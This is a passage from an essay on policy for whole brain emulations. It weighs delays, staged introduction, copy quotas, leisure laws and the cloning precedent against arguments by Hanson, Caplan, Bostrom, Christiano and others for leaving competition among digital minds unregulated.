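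Cheaper scanning would also weaken the advantage of the first few people, because a laboratory could scan many people for what it now costs to scan one. The evidence so far supports Hanson. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm, in the 1980s, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The cost halved roughly every five years, whereas hardware costs in the example halve every two. The decline may be speeding up, though. Schons says that a tracing program Google released in 2025 cuts the amount of human checking by a factor of about 80.

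Delay would be most useful if governments used the time to build effective institutions. With an enforceable limit on total runtime, a government could admit only 1,000 minds even if firms could afford 32,000. But firms would have a growing incentive to evade the limit as emulation became cheaper. When an hour of emulated work costs $20 and sells for $200, each dollar a firm spends on hidden hardware brings in $10. If the limit kept the price at $200, a dollar spent ten years later would bring in $320.

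Ordinary people could use a delay to prepare. Hanson advised that people who expected emulations should depend less on wages, by buying shares and property and perhaps selling part of their future pay. Someone who saved a tenth of their pay for ten years at 5% interest would have about 1.3 years' pay. If those savings then doubled every month along with the economy, a year later they would be worth more than 5,000 years' pay. Many people save nothing, so a government that relied on this kind of preparation would probably have to buy shares for them.

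The case for delay assumes that governments use the time to prepare. A legislature with ten years to prepare for emulations may spend most of that time on other business because they haven't arrived yet, and another country may go ahead with them in the meantime.

### Admitting emulations in stages

Introducing emulations in stages would let officials learn from real emulations while there were few of them. The first stage might involve only animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of an emulated animal uncertain and proposes judging its treatment by analogy with a real one. On that approach, an experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would need the same justification if the mouse were software.

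Animal trials would also protect the first human volunteers. Scanning destroys the brain, so a laboratory that later discovers it missed an important molecule can't scan that brain again. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* warns that if an emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, it might talk normally at first and then change over days or weeks, much as long-term drug use can change a person. Before the human stage, it would be sensible to require that emulated mice still learn and behave like real mice after a simulated year, which would take less than a calendar year if the emulations ran faster than real mice.

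A government could also let laboratories scan people but not run the scans. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that emulation may be safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them, because more people would then already be scanned when emulation begins. They are less confident of this than of their view about timing. If scans of 1,000 people were in storage when the first could run, no single copy family would have a monopoly. But wages might fall faster, because Hanson roughly estimates that 1,000 competing originals are about enough to bring pay close to running costs.

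Once emulations were running, a cap on copies per person would slow their growth by spreading the cost of each scan over fewer copies. If a scan cost $1 billion, a limit of 100 copies would add $10 million to the cost of each copy. Few employers would pay that, so the cap could slow growth almost as much as a ban until scanning became cheap.

A cap on the total could rise by steps. If it began at 100 minds and went up tenfold every year, it would reach a billion after seven years, by which time hardware would be about 11 times cheaper. It is hard to choose conditions for each step that officials can check and won't waive under pressure. One candidate is computer security, because Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their processing time from thieves, and could destabilise relations between countries if they couldn't. A government might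 therefore hold the cap at 100 until hired attackers had tried for a year to steal a mind or the processors it ran on, and failed. Firms that had already bought computers for the next stage would lobby hard for the government to declare the test passed.

A cap on emulations' speed affects how much time there is to get these policies right. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Shulman, Salamon argues that a world of emulations is "not a stable state". If human researchers can eventually write software with general human abilities, emulated researchers can do it sooner, so the emulation stage ends when they succeed unless someone stops the research. Salamon and Shulman give no estimate in years. If the remaining work would take human researchers 20 years, a team running at 1,000 times human speed could do the thinking in about a week. In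 practice it would need longer, because the computers it used to test its ideas would seem 1,000 times slower to the team.

A speed cap would keep the stage from ending within days, but Salamon's talk makes clear that it would also leave researchers less time to work on AI safety. The United States was about four years ahead of any rival in building the atomic bomb. A country with the same lead in emulation could run its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, giving them 4,000 years to think about how to build AI safely before anyone caught up, instead of the four they would have at human speed.

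A speed cap might not be needed in the first years of emulation. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that current chips could run an emulation at no more than about five times human speed. For each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, the chips must update every neuron and exchange the results before starting the next step. At 100 times human speed, they would have a millionth of a second for each step, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

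### Human cloning as a precedent

Governments have already banned one way of copying people, human cloning. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. The Council of Europe adopted a protocol against cloning human beings later that year, and dozens of countries passed their own laws. Scientists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has produced evidence of a cloned person.

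The bans on cloning babies held without a binding global treaty. United Nations members disagreed over whether to prohibit cloning embryos for research as well, so in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34. The United States still has no federal law that expressly forbids cloning a baby. Scientific opinion and the risk of a deformed child seem to have done much to deter people from trying.

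Brain models would cause a similar dispute, because researchers want detailed ones for testing treatments. A ban would have to distinguish a medical model from a person. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A law based on that threshold alone would cover the Fudan simulation, which is far from being a person, but would not cover a working mind with 89% of the neurons.

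Britain had this problem in 2001, when the High Court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the country's embryo law because it defined embryos as products of fertilisation. Within three weeks, Parliament banned placing such embryos in a woman. In an economy that doubled every two weeks, output would have grown to about two and a half times its original level in that time.

Cloning was also much easier to give up than emulation would be. A clone is a baby who can't work for many years, and people who want children have safer ways to have them, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. An emulation could start work immediately and pay for its own hardware, so a ban would have to restrain employers and investors rather than a few fringe doctors.

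A ban on emulation would be easiest to enforce before anyone has scanned a human brain, because the thousands of microscopes needed for a scan would be hard to hide. Once a working mind exists as a file, a single leak could permanently defeat the ban. A government that wanted a ban would therefore have to act early, while both the harm and the medical benefits it was giving up were still hypothetical.

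### If AI does the work first

In his 1994 argument, Hanson assumes that emulations arrive before anyone can write software of human ability. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* concludes that they almost certainly won't. It estimates that even if AI could do most human intellectual work tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least six months longer, and more likely over a year. Faster thinking wouldn't remove the delay, because cells take months to grow and someone has to test the process on mice.

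Emulations would then struggle to find work. If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run and worked at one to five times human speed, it would cost $8,000 to $40,000 to do what a human does in an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Better hardware would make AI cheaper too, so waiting wouldn't close the gap. These figures are rough, and someone might find a far more compact way to run a mind. But a faithful emulation would still have to reproduce the brain's activity, much of which has nothing to do with abstract thought.

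In the contract lawyer's calculation, the wage would be below her running cost from the start, so no lender would pay for a copy. People would still make emulations to go on living, or to keep a particular person's company or judgment, and those emulations would live on savings or someone's generosity. Minimum wages and leisure laws would do little for them, but guaranteed runtime would help them a great deal. Selection would favour emulations with rich or devoted sponsors over tireless workers.

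Delaying emulations wouldn't protect human wages in that world, since AI would already be competing for the jobs. A delay would also be less likely to make their arrival sudden. Hanson noted in 1994 that his argument didn't apply to machines that build things atom by atom, because if they came late, ordinary manufacturing would have improved in the meantime and they would change less. Similarly, the more AI improves during a delay, the less difference an emulated lawyer would make.

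An economy with nobody conscious in it, which Bostrom feared, could arise even without emulations. In that case, a ban on emulating people would shut out some of the eudaemonic agents he wanted to protect.

Governments could restore the order of events Hanson assumed by halting AI development. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* treats a worldwide moratorium on AI as the best case for investing in emulation, but describes one as unlikely. If an emulation took 12 months to develop and the moratorium had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, the chance of it lasting long enough would be a little over a third. The chips built for AI would still exist, and by the end of 2027 there would be enough to run about 5,000 minds. Employers would have lost their cheapest substitute for human workers, so a government that halted AI to protect jobs would need limits on copying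 in place before the first emulation was ready.

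## The case for leaving competition alone

All the measures described so far would have drawbacks, and the disaster they are meant to prevent may never happen. Copies living in poverty might still enjoy their lives, and good values might survive competition without any help. Hanson also argues that restrictions would do harm by preventing a vast number of lives and stopping civilisation from correcting its mistakes.

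### Whether poor copies would have good lives

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks readers who dislike the future he describes to look at it as its residents would. An emulated lawyer on a subsistence wage may be proud of her work, enjoy her evenings in a virtual palace, and be sharply critical of how people live now.

Her approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying changes who gets to give an opinion. In the earlier quota example, the 1% who were eager to copy themselves grew to 91% of the population. Support for copying could rise that far without anyone changing their mind. The 91% might be happy, which matters if the question is how their lives feel to them. But their numbers are no reason to think the people who refused to copy themselves were mistaken.

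Alexander admits that it is hard to object, on grounds of happiness alone, to a world of people who love working 18 hours a day, but he still objects. He accepts that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are his and he would defend them. He is impatient with people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value because they think their own values would have shocked their ancestors. He suspects that they are picturing descendants only slightly more progressive than themselves.

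Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that Alexander seems to find people valuable only when they are at leisure, having sex or letting their minds wander. Hanson argued that most of the people we admire today are workaholics, and he doesn't see why equally devoted emulations would be worthless. This part of the disagreement is about value, so better knowledge of emulations wouldn't settle it.

Whether copies would be content is a factual question. Caplan asked on Econlib why their creators wouldn't motivate them with threats of pain, hunger and sudden death. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well there. Caplan thinks employers avoid it because their workers would quit.

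In a second exchange on Econlib, Hanson said that most people in history were not slaves and that slaves are not known for being productive. He compared emulations to the few hundred most productive people alive, and said nobody uses torture to motivate them. Caplan replied that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of death and built a bomb quickly.

Caplan also explained that terror often fails because owners don't know what their slaves can do, so they set the wrong targets. If an owner threatens to kill everyone who produces less than the top tenth, he has to kill 90% of them. But someone who owns 1,000 copies of one lawyer knows almost exactly how much each can do, so he can demand that much and rarely have to carry out the threat.

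Hanson's best evidence comes from workers who are free to quit, while Caplan draws his from workers who can't leave. The argument that copies would be contented therefore depends on a right to quit that employers can't evade by reloading an earlier version of the worker. Such a right would itself restrict the market, though much less than a copy quota would.

An employer might also make copies content directly. Alexander worries that bosses could control the parts of an emulation's brain that produce pleasure, and so make her want nothing except her task. She could truthfully say she was happy. People who care only about happiness would have little to object to, but others would think she had lost most of what made her life worth living.

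### Humans who live on their investments

Caplan thinks the future Hanson describes would be better for humans than Hanson makes it sound. If humans owned most of the capital, emulated workers would not dominate them any more than a company's staff dominate its shareholders. Alexander imagines humans spending enough on a cheeseburger to keep thousands of emulations in luxury for a lifetime.

How much owners gain depends on growth. Hanson told an Econlib reader that most of a subsistence economy's output goes to what its workers need to keep going. Owners live on the rest. If their share stayed constant while the economy doubled every month, their income would be 4,096 times larger after a year.

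Caplan finds the idea of an economy that doubles every month absurd, because faster growth runs into new bottlenecks, such as zoning laws and scarce natural resources. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. If growth rose from 3% to 6%, owners would be only about 3% richer after a year than they would otherwise have been. That gain would do little for people who had lost their wages and owned nothing.

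Humans could also lose their property. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing it. If 100 generations pass in one human year, the chance that one of them does so is

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39%

The result depends on how long a generation lasts. At 1,000 times human speed, 40 generations of 25 subjective years each would pass in a calendar year, and the risk would be about 18%. Even an 18% risk is a bad gamble if the new owners would also kill the old ones. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" for the year or two the era might last, and that he could say little about what would follow.

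Caplan himself doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks employers would copy the most docile people they could find, who would pose no serious threat. If he is right, the emulations would be much less like ordinary people than Hanson expects, which would make humans' property safer but value erosion more likely.

### What happiness costs

Joyless minds can drive out joyful ones only if joy makes a mind less competitive. McCluskey thinks the disadvantage may be small, because the instructions that make a mind value fun should need far less computing than its intelligence does, and engineers might design minds that enjoy their work. He warns, though, that people tend to underestimate how small disadvantages add up over many rounds of copying.

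Suppose joyful minds leave a fraction *s* fewer copies than joyless ones in each round. After *n* rounds, the number of joyful minds for each joyless one has changed by a factor of

(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Growth alone allows few rounds of competition. A population that began with one kilogram of computers would use up all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms, after 176 doublings. If joyful and joyless minds began in equal numbers and joy reduced the number of copies by 1% each round, there would be about one joyful mind for every six joyless ones at the end. If the reduction were one part in a billion, the difference would be far too small to notice.

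But selection can continue after growth stops, because owners can still replace one mind with another on the same computer. If joyful minds had a 1% disadvantage in each round, they would be practically extinct after 1,000 more rounds, but if the disadvantage were one part in a billion, their share of the population would barely change.

Nobody knows the value of *s*. It could even be negative for some pleasures, if Hanson is right that breaks and love affairs help people work, but Alexander expects employers to find ways to do without them.

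He also describes how happiness might disappear even if it were cheap. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars saves money by replacing its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace its shareholders, and trucks that carry materials between factories replace its customers. Each change is profitable, but by the end nobody is left who wants anything for its own sake, so the company has no reason to make anyone happy even though it could afford to.

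McCluskey suggests that governments might wait to suppress minds that have lost something valuable until they make up 1% or 2% of the population, much as most laws aim to keep crime tolerable rather than eliminate it. Such minds would take about 460 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half if they gained 1% on the others in each generation, but less than seven weeks if they doubled every week while the number of other minds stayed the same. McCluskey expects changes to existing emulations to bring only small gains, which would leave time to react. But he admits that authorities would need to be able to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough that nobody could fool them.

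### Patient minds with good values

A mind that loves music can work as hard as its rivals, invest everything it earns, and put off playing until the competition is over. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, discusses arguments of this kind by Shulman and by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher.

Christiano points out that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever their goals. If one person hopes to fill the universe with happy people and another hopes to fill it with copies of himself, both will start by expanding. He concludes that selection rewards patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors earn more, and people who care what governments will look like in a century put their political effort into shaping them.

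Christiano gives two reasons why history has looked different. Animals, including humans, mostly follow short-term drives instead of planning backwards from a distant goal. They also can't reliably pass on their values, because their children form their own. Even a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, whose values gradually replace those of its founder. Copying would largely solve the second problem, at least at first.

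He also suspects that people who deliberately try to do good would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. If they did 1,000 times as much good with each dollar as everyone else, their 1% would produce 91% of the total. This assumes that the other 99% doesn't cause suffering.

In 2012, Shulman made an argument about two civilisations settling space. One wants to create rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. The first civilisation's probes also carry instructions to start creating good lives once there is nothing left to claim.

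Shulman estimates that the instructions might add a billionth to the data on board and slow the probes by a trillionth. After the rival had travelled ten billion light years, the probes would be only a hundredth of a light year behind. In an endless universe even that handicap would eventually matter, but the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. Hanson agreed that the plan could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

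Tomasik thinks these arguments make it plausible that some altruists would survive, but he expects them to remain a minority. Selfish people can be patient too, especially if they expect to live for billions of years. Companies and armies already plan strategically, and rich people who want to stay rich will invest in powerful AI. Much of today's kindness may come from emotions that selection would weed out. If Hanson is right about mass poverty, Tomasik expects concern for the powerless to fade. But he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change in either direction, so his starting guess is that the mix of selfishness and altruism among the powerful will stay much as it is now.

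Some good values also can't be postponed. A family can put off its concerts for a thousand years, but if it tortures its workers now to grow faster, being kind later won't undo the harm. Suppose a family's wealth doubles every four weeks if it uses torture and every five weeks if it doesn't. After a year, a family that used torture would be about six times richer than one that started with the same wealth and refused. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith treats the possibility that good values are inherently at a disadvantage as the hardest version of the problem.

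### Bostrom's three doubts about the market

People who value eudaemonic agents might be able to protect them without government help, by investing in unconscious machines and spending the profits on lives they think worth living. Bostrom notes that governments today don't tax investment to make people enjoy themselves more, and asks why this case should be different. But he also gives three reasons to doubt that the market would be enough.

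Property rights may not hold. Shulman's patient settlers could compete for unclaimed parts of space if they set out early enough, but patience would not protect them from robbery or unfair laws. Even a market with no limits on copying would need courts and police strong enough to restrain its richest members.

Values may also not last. Christiano's argument implies that patient minds have a strong motive to choose successors who share their values. They might still fail to do so, especially if they have to suppress those values for a very long time to compete.

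Bostrom's remaining doubt is that people would leave others to pay for his conservation fund. Suppose the survival of eudaemonic agents is worth $10 to each of a million people, and each dollar given to the fund raises the chance of survival by one in a million. A dollar then brings the group $10 of benefit, but the giver gets only a thousandth of a cent, so most people would keep their money.

Copy families might do somewhat better if their members acted together. But if the million people belonged to 1,000 equal families, each family would get back one cent for every dollar it gave, which is still far too little. A family would gain from giving only if it had more than a tenth of the group's stake in the outcome. With smaller families, someone would have to organise a binding agreement to contribute, or a government would have to collect the money through taxes.

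These doubts are mostly about facts, such as how often minds would steal or how long their tastes would last. Two people could agree completely about what makes a life good and still disagree about whether to trust the market.

### The lives that restrictions would prevent

Restrictions could also do harm. Enforcing them might lead to tyranny, and Hanson thinks delaying emulations would make their arrival more sudden. He also objects to preventing lives, and that objection would apply even if a restriction worked perfectly.

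How much the prevented lives matter depends on how one compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, the better outcome has the greater sum of wellbeing, while on the average view it has more wellbeing per person. In the invented example below, a life with a wellbeing of zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| | With a copy quota | Without a quota |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
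| Wellbeing of each copy | 50 | 1 |
| Total wellbeing | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average wellbeing | 50 | 1 |

On the total view, the quota destroys 95% of the value. On the average view, it makes the world 50 times better.

Hughes thinks only existing people have rights, so on his view the 999,000 copies that are never made have no complaint. He would still have to weigh the gain to the 1,000 remaining copies against the losses to humans who own capital, since those humans exist either way.

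Each view has consequences that many people find hard to accept. The total view implies that for any population with wonderful lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. When Hughes asked Hanson in their debate whether he accepted it, Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. He was glad that other people had created him and thought they deserved praise for it.

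The average view implies that adding happy people can make a world worse. If a million copies with a wellbeing of 40 joined the 1,000 in the table without harming them, the average would fall from 50 to about 40, even though every newcomer would be glad to be alive. The view also implies that adding miserable people would improve a world whose existing inhabitants were even more miserable.

Even someone who accepts the total view needs to know whether the poor copies' lives are worth living. If each copy without the quota had a wellbeing of −1 instead of 1, the total would be −1,000,000, and preventing those lives would be a great benefit. Answering that question would require facts about how copies feel and a judgement about how good a life must be to be worth living.

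The wellbeing of the 50 minds under the quota is also uncertain. Tomasik warns that even without competition, minds might suffer because suffering helps them learn quickly, and that people might run simulations of wild nature, including its pain. He would still be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition.

The total view doesn't always favour an unregulated market, because employers choose minds for their output, not their happiness. At an elasticity of labour demand of 3, the 30% leisure law discussed earlier cuts the number of copies by about half. Someone who holds the total view should support the law if it more than doubles each copy's wellbeing. At an elasticity of 0.5, the law increases the number of copies by about 20%.

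A quota can also limit the number of copies without limiting the amount of life they experience. If 1,000 copies run at 1,000 times human speed, they have as many hours of experience as a million copies at human speed. A supporter of the total view who counted wellbeing by the hour would see no loss. But such a quota does little to raise pay. A cap on total runtime would raise pay by preventing those hours of life.

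### Selection as a cure for cultural drift

Hanson has recently made a different argument for competition. When many cultures compete, those with harmful habits tend to lose ground. He thinks the world now has too few distinct cultures, and too little competition among them, for this to work, so its dominant culture can drift towards habits that make it less able to survive.

Hanson expects world population to start falling within a few decades and innovation to nearly stop. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would eventually take over. A group of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years would pass eight billion in less than 300 years. He thinks such a group's civilisation might then grow rich and start drifting too.

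Digital minds could break this cycle. If people could create them wherever it was profitable, and the minds could choose their own ways of life, they would form many new cultures that changed quickly and competed hard. Hanson thinks people should be eager for a world of many poor digital minds because the pressure on them would keep their cultures healthy. He doubts that emulations or human-level AI will arrive before innovation stops, which he expects after about 70 more years' worth of progress. One of his readers replied that 70 years is a very long time, given how much today's AI already resembles human intelligence.

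*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* offers some support for trusting competition. Millidge argues that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through the same competition for scarce resources that produced the complexity of life. If competition produced love and curiosity once, it could perhaps produce them again.

Bostrom gives a reason to be careful about treating evolution's record of progress as evidence. Suppose life begins on a million planets and dies out on 999,000 of them before any intelligent creature evolves. Observers on the other 1,000 planets will see a long record of progress and none of the failures, so they can learn little from that record about how reliable evolution is. Even if progress was almost inevitable in the past, the conditions that made friendship and play useful might not last.

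A culture can also be good at surviving without being worth preserving. One of Hanson's readers imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer, who would understand very little of it but still recognise families, love and beauty. The same visitor would find nothing to care about in a future of spotless, empty houses kept by minds that wanted only to clean.

People can disagree with Hanson on the factual question of whether the dominant culture is headed for decline, and on the value question of whether an adaptive culture is better than a declining one that people love. Falling birth rates are at least some evidence that he is right about the decline.

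Hanson would also welcome a reform that fixed the problem without digital minds. He favours futarchy, a system in which people agree on a goal and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve it, but he considers every such reform unlikely to succeed.

His argument is stronger against some restrictions than others. An equal copy quota that nobody can sell would prevent the selection he wants, because successful families could not outgrow the rest. A leisure law would still let families follow different customs and compete in the rest of their time.

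### Whether restrictions amount to servitude

Hanson also objects to how people plan to treat digital minds. Humans teach their children when they are young, then let them change their culture as adults. Many people are horrified by the idea of giving digital minds the same freedom. They want to keep those minds obedient to humans and tied to present human culture, which to Hanson looks a lot like slavery.

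Brin made a similar point in his comments on the debate between Hanson and Hughes. He compared emulations to plankton, which would not welcome forced birth control. Emulations would probably consider it moral to copy themselves whenever they could, and immoral for the owners of the computers to stop them. Brin hopes that people can improve on nature's cycles of growth and mass death, but he thinks those who want to overrule nature have to prove that they know better.

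The charge of servitude fits some restrictions much better than others. It would fit a law that made emulations work for humans and forbade them to develop new values. Hughes's leisure law would do nearly the opposite by giving emulations time that no employer could claim. A copy quota falls in between. It would restrict a freedom that emulations would care about, but a society could apply similar limits to everyone, as Hughes thinks it may have to if humans stop dying of old age. The quota would look more like servitude if only humans could vote on it.

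Competition could also produce minds that serve willingly. The reader who imagined the empty houses thought that letting someone clean for almost no pay would not be slavery if that was what they had always wanted most. He was less sure it would be right to create such a person on purpose. An employer who searches thousands of candidates for the most obedient worker and then makes a million copies of her comes close to doing that, even without designing anyone.
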